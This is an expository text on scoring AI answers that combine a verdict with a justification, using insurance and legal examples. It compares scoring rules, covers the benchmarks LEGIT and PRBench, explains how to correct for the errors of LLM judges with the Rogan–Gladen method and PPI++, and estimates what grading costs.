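| Weighted sum, half for each score | 72 | 72 | Tie |
| Both must pass | 54 | 64 | B |
| Gate: a wrong verdict scores 0, a right one earns the mark for its reasons | 61 | 59 | A |
| Two figures: right verdicts and correct-answer gap | 90, gap 40 | 80, gap 20 | The reader decides |

With a weighted sum, model A wins if the verdict counts for more than half of the total, and model B wins if it counts for less. The gate gives the same result as the both-must-pass rule if the grader marks the reasons only as pass or fail. The table assumes marks out of 100, with sound justifications averaging 80 and unsound ones 50. If the unsound ones averaged less than 40, model B would win.

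These rules differ in how heavily they penalize unsound reasons. Suppose a wrong verdict costs the insurer 1 unit and a right verdict with unsound reasons costs c. Model A then costs 0.10 + 0.36c per claim and model B costs 0.20 + 0.16c, so model B is cheaper only if c is above 0.5. Verdict-only grading sets c at 0, and the both-must-pass rule sets it at 1. In a weighted sum, c is the weight on the justification. An insurer might set c near 0 if its staff rewrite every letter, but should set it higher if it sends the letters unread.

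Reporting two figures leaves that choice to the reader, who can still calculate the 54% by multiplying 90% by 1 − 0.40. But the gap is misleading without the verdict score, because a model that is right in only 10% of cases, but always for sound reasons, has a gap of zero.

### What a weighted sum hides

LEGIT gives 5 points for the court's order, 2 for covering the issues and 3 for deciding them correctly, so an answer with the right order and no reasons scores the same as one with the wrong order that covers every issue and decides it correctly. Lee and colleagues gave the order the most points because predicting it is the basic goal of the task. They gave more points for deciding issues correctly than for covering them because deciding them correctly takes more precise reasoning. These reasons justify the ranking of the three parts but not the exact points.

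That tie should be rare. The law determines the court's order in LEGIT's cases, so a model that decides every issue as the court did will usually get the order right. Lee and colleagues found that answers that scored better on the issues were much more likely to have the right order.

Ties between averages are easier to produce than ties between single answers. A model that gets 90% of orders right but covers and correctly decides only 30% of the issues averages 4.5 + 0.6 + 0.9, or 6.0. A model that gets 40% of orders right and 80% of the issues averages 2.0 + 1.6 + 2.4, also 6.0. The second model's developer should look for a fault in the last step, where the model goes from the issues to the order, but the first model's developer should look elsewhere. If the order were worth more than half the points, any answer with the right order would score higher than any answer with the wrong one,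 but two very different models could still have the same average.

### Must-pass rules and their price

Educational testers call a scoring rule compensatory if a strong result on one part can make up for a weak result on another, as on the new American bar exam. A conjunctive rule requires a pass on every part. Professional licensing bodies commonly use conjunctive rules, according to *A Checklist for Evaluating Credentialing Testing Programs*.

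*An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment* (2017) describes licensing tests that require both a sufficient total score and a pass on one or a few items that the testers consider critical. An evaluator of the insurer's model could likewise add up the points but fail any answer that relies on a deadline the insurer had waived.

Conjunctive rules make pass-or-fail decisions less reliable. Onishi (2018) compared the rules on 251 people's results in four medical assessments. The reliability of the decision was 0.86 when good results could offset bad ones, and 0.33 when people had to pass all four. Every extra requirement is another chance for a grading error to fail someone who deserves to pass. If grading errors fail 10% of good candidates on each of four parts, and the errors are independent, only 66% of candidates who are good at everything will pass.

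A rule that combines only a verdict and a justification is less prone to this problem, because an answer key settles the verdict almost without error. But the justification grade may itself require passing several checks, as in RGDT-Bench, where grounds count as complete only if they pass five. If each check independently failed 3% of sound answers by mistake, about 14% of sound answers would fail overall.

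Testers also disagree about how to grade the reasons. In analytic marking, the grader marks each part of an answer and combines the marks, while in holistic marking the grader gives the whole answer one mark. Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, found that assessors gave the same grade 66% of the time with analytic marking and 46% with holistic marking (kappa 0.60 and 0.41). LEGIT's model judges also agreed more when they graded issue by issue.

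Sadler objects in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that a list of parts cannot represent the full complexity of such judgments and can distort the grade. The objection has some force for arguments, since an answer can contain every item on a list without connecting them. Better agreement between graders doesn't answer the objection, because they can agree on a distorted grade. An evaluator could grade each part separately, have experts also give a sample of the answers a single overall mark, and read the answers where the two marks differ most.

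### One lawful answer or several defensible ones

The both-must-pass rule suits the insurer's case because the insurer's rule allows only one verdict on each claim, so a wrong verdict is a failure whatever the reasons. A gate also gives no credit for a wrong verdict, but it doesn't grade the reasons for that verdict, which could show where the model went wrong.

In MoReBench's expedition case, pushing on and turning back may both be defensible. If the evaluator accepts any defensible verdict, nearly every answer passes the verdict check, so requiring both the verdict and the justification to pass gives almost the same result as using the justification score alone. The expedition rubric accordingly gives the conclusion little weight.

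Using one formula for both open and closed cases works badly. If the verdict counts for half the score, almost every model gets that half automatically in open cases, which halves the score differences between good and bad reasoning. It is better to report the two kinds of case separately. To sort them, an evaluator can ask several experts for a verdict and treat a case as open if the experts disagree but accept one another's arguments as respectable.

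### How PRBench weights conclusions

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2026) gives the verdict no separate score. The benchmark has 600 tasks in finance and 500 in law, written by 182 professionals. Each task has a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria with weights from −10 to +10. The category "Application of Law to the Facts" covers both legal outcomes and the reasoning leading to them.

One task concerns a man in New Hampshire who used his phone to record a police officer searching his house without a warrant. The officer arrested him in his driveway, and he now faces a felony wiretapping charge because the video has sound. His lawyer asks for the best strategy before trial. The rubric has more than twenty criteria, including these:

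| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Cites *Glik v. Cunniffe*, the leading case in that federal circuit | +10 |
| States that people have a constitutional right to record police officers on duty in public places | +10 |
| States that the wiretapping charge will probably be dismissed | +8 |
| States that the client meant to record an illegal search, not to break the wiretapping law | +8 |
| Suggests putting the arguments to the prosecutor before filing a motion | +3 |

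A correct prediction earns fewer points than citing a single case, so an answer that gives only the prediction would score very low.

An argument can count for more than the weight of any single criterion suggests. Three other criteria, worth 8 points each, all depend on the argument that the officer could not reasonably expect to go unrecorded. One applies it to the driveway, one to the house and one to the question of consent. A model that makes this argument can therefore earn 24 points, three times the value of predicting the outcome, although the experts were instructed to avoid redundant criteria.

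Akyürek and colleagues score an answer as follows:

score = sum of the weights of all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive weights

On the four expedition criteria from the earlier MoReBench example, this rule would give answer A (3 + 1) ÷ 6, or 67%, and answer B, which abandons Alex, (3 + 1 − 3) ÷ 6, or 17%. Under MoReBench's rule they scored 78% and 44%. A blank answer would score 0% under this rule instead of 33%, which makes more sense.

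The best model on Scale AI's *PRBench Legal* leaderboard scored 61.2 out of 100 in early December 2026. The leaderboard also reports that models often reach correct conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning. The score can't show how often this happens, because it combines conclusions with reasons. Because the rubrics are public, an evaluator could tag the criteria that state an outcome, score them separately and calculate a correct-answer gap.

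### How grading errors distort the gap

So far the grader has made no mistakes. Let g be the true correct-answer gap, a the false-alarm rate (the share of sound justifications that the grader fails) and m the miss rate (the share of unsound ones that the grader passes). Then:

observed gap = g(1 − m) + (1 − g)a

If 100 of 1,000 right verdicts have unsound justifications, the true gap is 10%. A grader with a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 15% would correctly fail 70 of the 100 unsound justifications and wrongly fail 135 of the 900 sound ones. The observed gap would be 20.5%, about twice the true gap, and about two thirds of the failed justifications would be sound.

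Errors can raise or lower the measured gap. They pull it towards a ÷ (a + m), the value at which false alarms and misses cancel out, which is 33% here. Model A's gap of 40% would be measured as 37%, and model B's gap of 20% as 26%. Under the both-must-pass rule, model B's lead would shrink from 10 points to 2.5.

The ranking can also change if the grader misses a larger share of one model's unsound justifications than of the other's. If it missed half of model A's, perhaps because they were more fluent, but still 30% of model B's, model A would appear to get both the verdict and the justification right in 64% of cases and model B in 59%.

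### Correcting for the errors

An evaluator who knows the error rates can work backwards from the observed gap. Multiplying out the formula gives:

observed gap = a + g(1 − a − m)

Subtracting a and dividing by the bracket then gives the true gap:

g = (observed gap − a) ÷ (1 − a − m)

In the example, the correction gives (0.205 − 0.15) ÷ 0.55 = 0.10, which is the true value. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends such a correction because some apparent progress between models may come from the judge's errors.

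Correcting for the judge's errors matters most when the gap between the verdict score and the justification score is small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model judge to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge recognised 87.1% of the pairs that matched and rejected 96.8% of those that didn't. At those rates, correction lowers an observed 5% share of matches to about 2% but hardly changes an observed share of 20%.

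The correction becomes unstable when 1 − a − m is close to zero, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. The divisor is close to zero for the judges that Zhao and colleagues tested without a reference solution. For GPT-5.6 Sol it is 0.066, so an error of 1 point in the observed gap moves the corrected gap by 15 points. For Gemini 3.8 Flash it is 0.005, which makes the correction unusable.

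It can also fail for lack of evidence about the judge:

- **Too few labels.** *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three human-labelled examples from which to estimate one of the error rates for a film catalogue. Three of the four corrected figures came out below zero.
- **A judge that flags nothing.** In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge passed a whole batch of conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. No formula can recover defects from a judge that reports none.
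- **Error rates for the wrong unit.** Benchmark makers often measure how well a judge grades single criteria. The formula needs the error rates for whole justifications, which may be very different.

An evaluator needs human labels to estimate a and m, and can also use those labels to measure the gap directly. Suppose the true gap is 10%, lawyers grade a random sample of 200 of a model's right verdicts, and a judge with the error rates above grades 1,000 others.

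| Estimate of the gap | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Lawyers' 200 labels alone | ± 4.2 points |
| Judge's figure, corrected with error rates from those labels | ± 10.3 points |
| Lawyers' labels, adjusted using the judge | ± 3.9 points |

For a single model, then, the corrected figure is worse than ignoring the judge. The last row uses PPI++, an alternative that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes:

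estimate = lawyers' gap in the sample + λ × (judge's gap overall − judge's gap in the sample)

The evaluator chooses λ to make the margin as small as possible. If the judge is useless, λ falls to about zero, leaving only the lawyers' figure. A judge as inaccurate as this one reduces the margin only slightly.

The Rogan–Gladen correction is more attractive when an evaluator tests many models and can reuse one set of error rates. Reusing them assumes that the judge has the same error rates on every model, which is false if the judge is more lenient towards some models. If the assumption holds, the correction never changes which model has the smaller gap, so an evaluator needs it only to report the size of the gaps or to combine them with verdict scores.

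### What the grading costs

Lee and colleagues paid lawyers about $187 an hour to check LEGIT's grading. Grading the 44 answers twice took 12.78 hours, or about nine minutes and $27 per grading. At that rate, 200 labels would cost about $5,400.

These lawyers were given a list of issues to check, and writing such a list takes longer than checking against one. At the same rate, a rubric that took one lawyer two hours to write and another an hour to review would cost $561, and rubrics for 500 cases would cost about $280,000. Extracting rubrics from court judgments avoids most of this expense, but only works for cases that a court has decided.

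Model judges are far cheaper than human graders, but grading justifications still takes much more computing than checking verdicts. PRBench's judge assesses each criterion separately. The legal tasks have 9,092 criteria, and Akyürek and colleagues ran each evaluation three times, so grading each model took over 27,000 judgments. They chose o4-mini as the judge because it cost less than the alternatives and agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Wang (2026) reports cutting the cost of such grading by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in *ProfBench*, another benchmark of professional work.

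Longer answers raise these fees because the judge has to read the whole answer for every criterion. Rubrics also encourage length, but longer answers don't always score well. On PRBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B wrote nearly twice as much as the best-scoring models.

PRBench's negative criteria discourage some padding, for example by deducting points for discussing a tax provision that doesn't apply. But rubric writers can't foresee every irrelevant remark. A standard that fails an answer for any false statement discourages length more strongly. If each statement has a 3% chance of being false, an answer with ten statements has a 74% chance of containing no false ones, and an answer with twenty has a 54% chance.

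A word limit makes every model choose what to include. The evaluator should first check that an expert can state complete grounds within the limit. Otherwise, the limit will cause the omissions that the rubric penalises.
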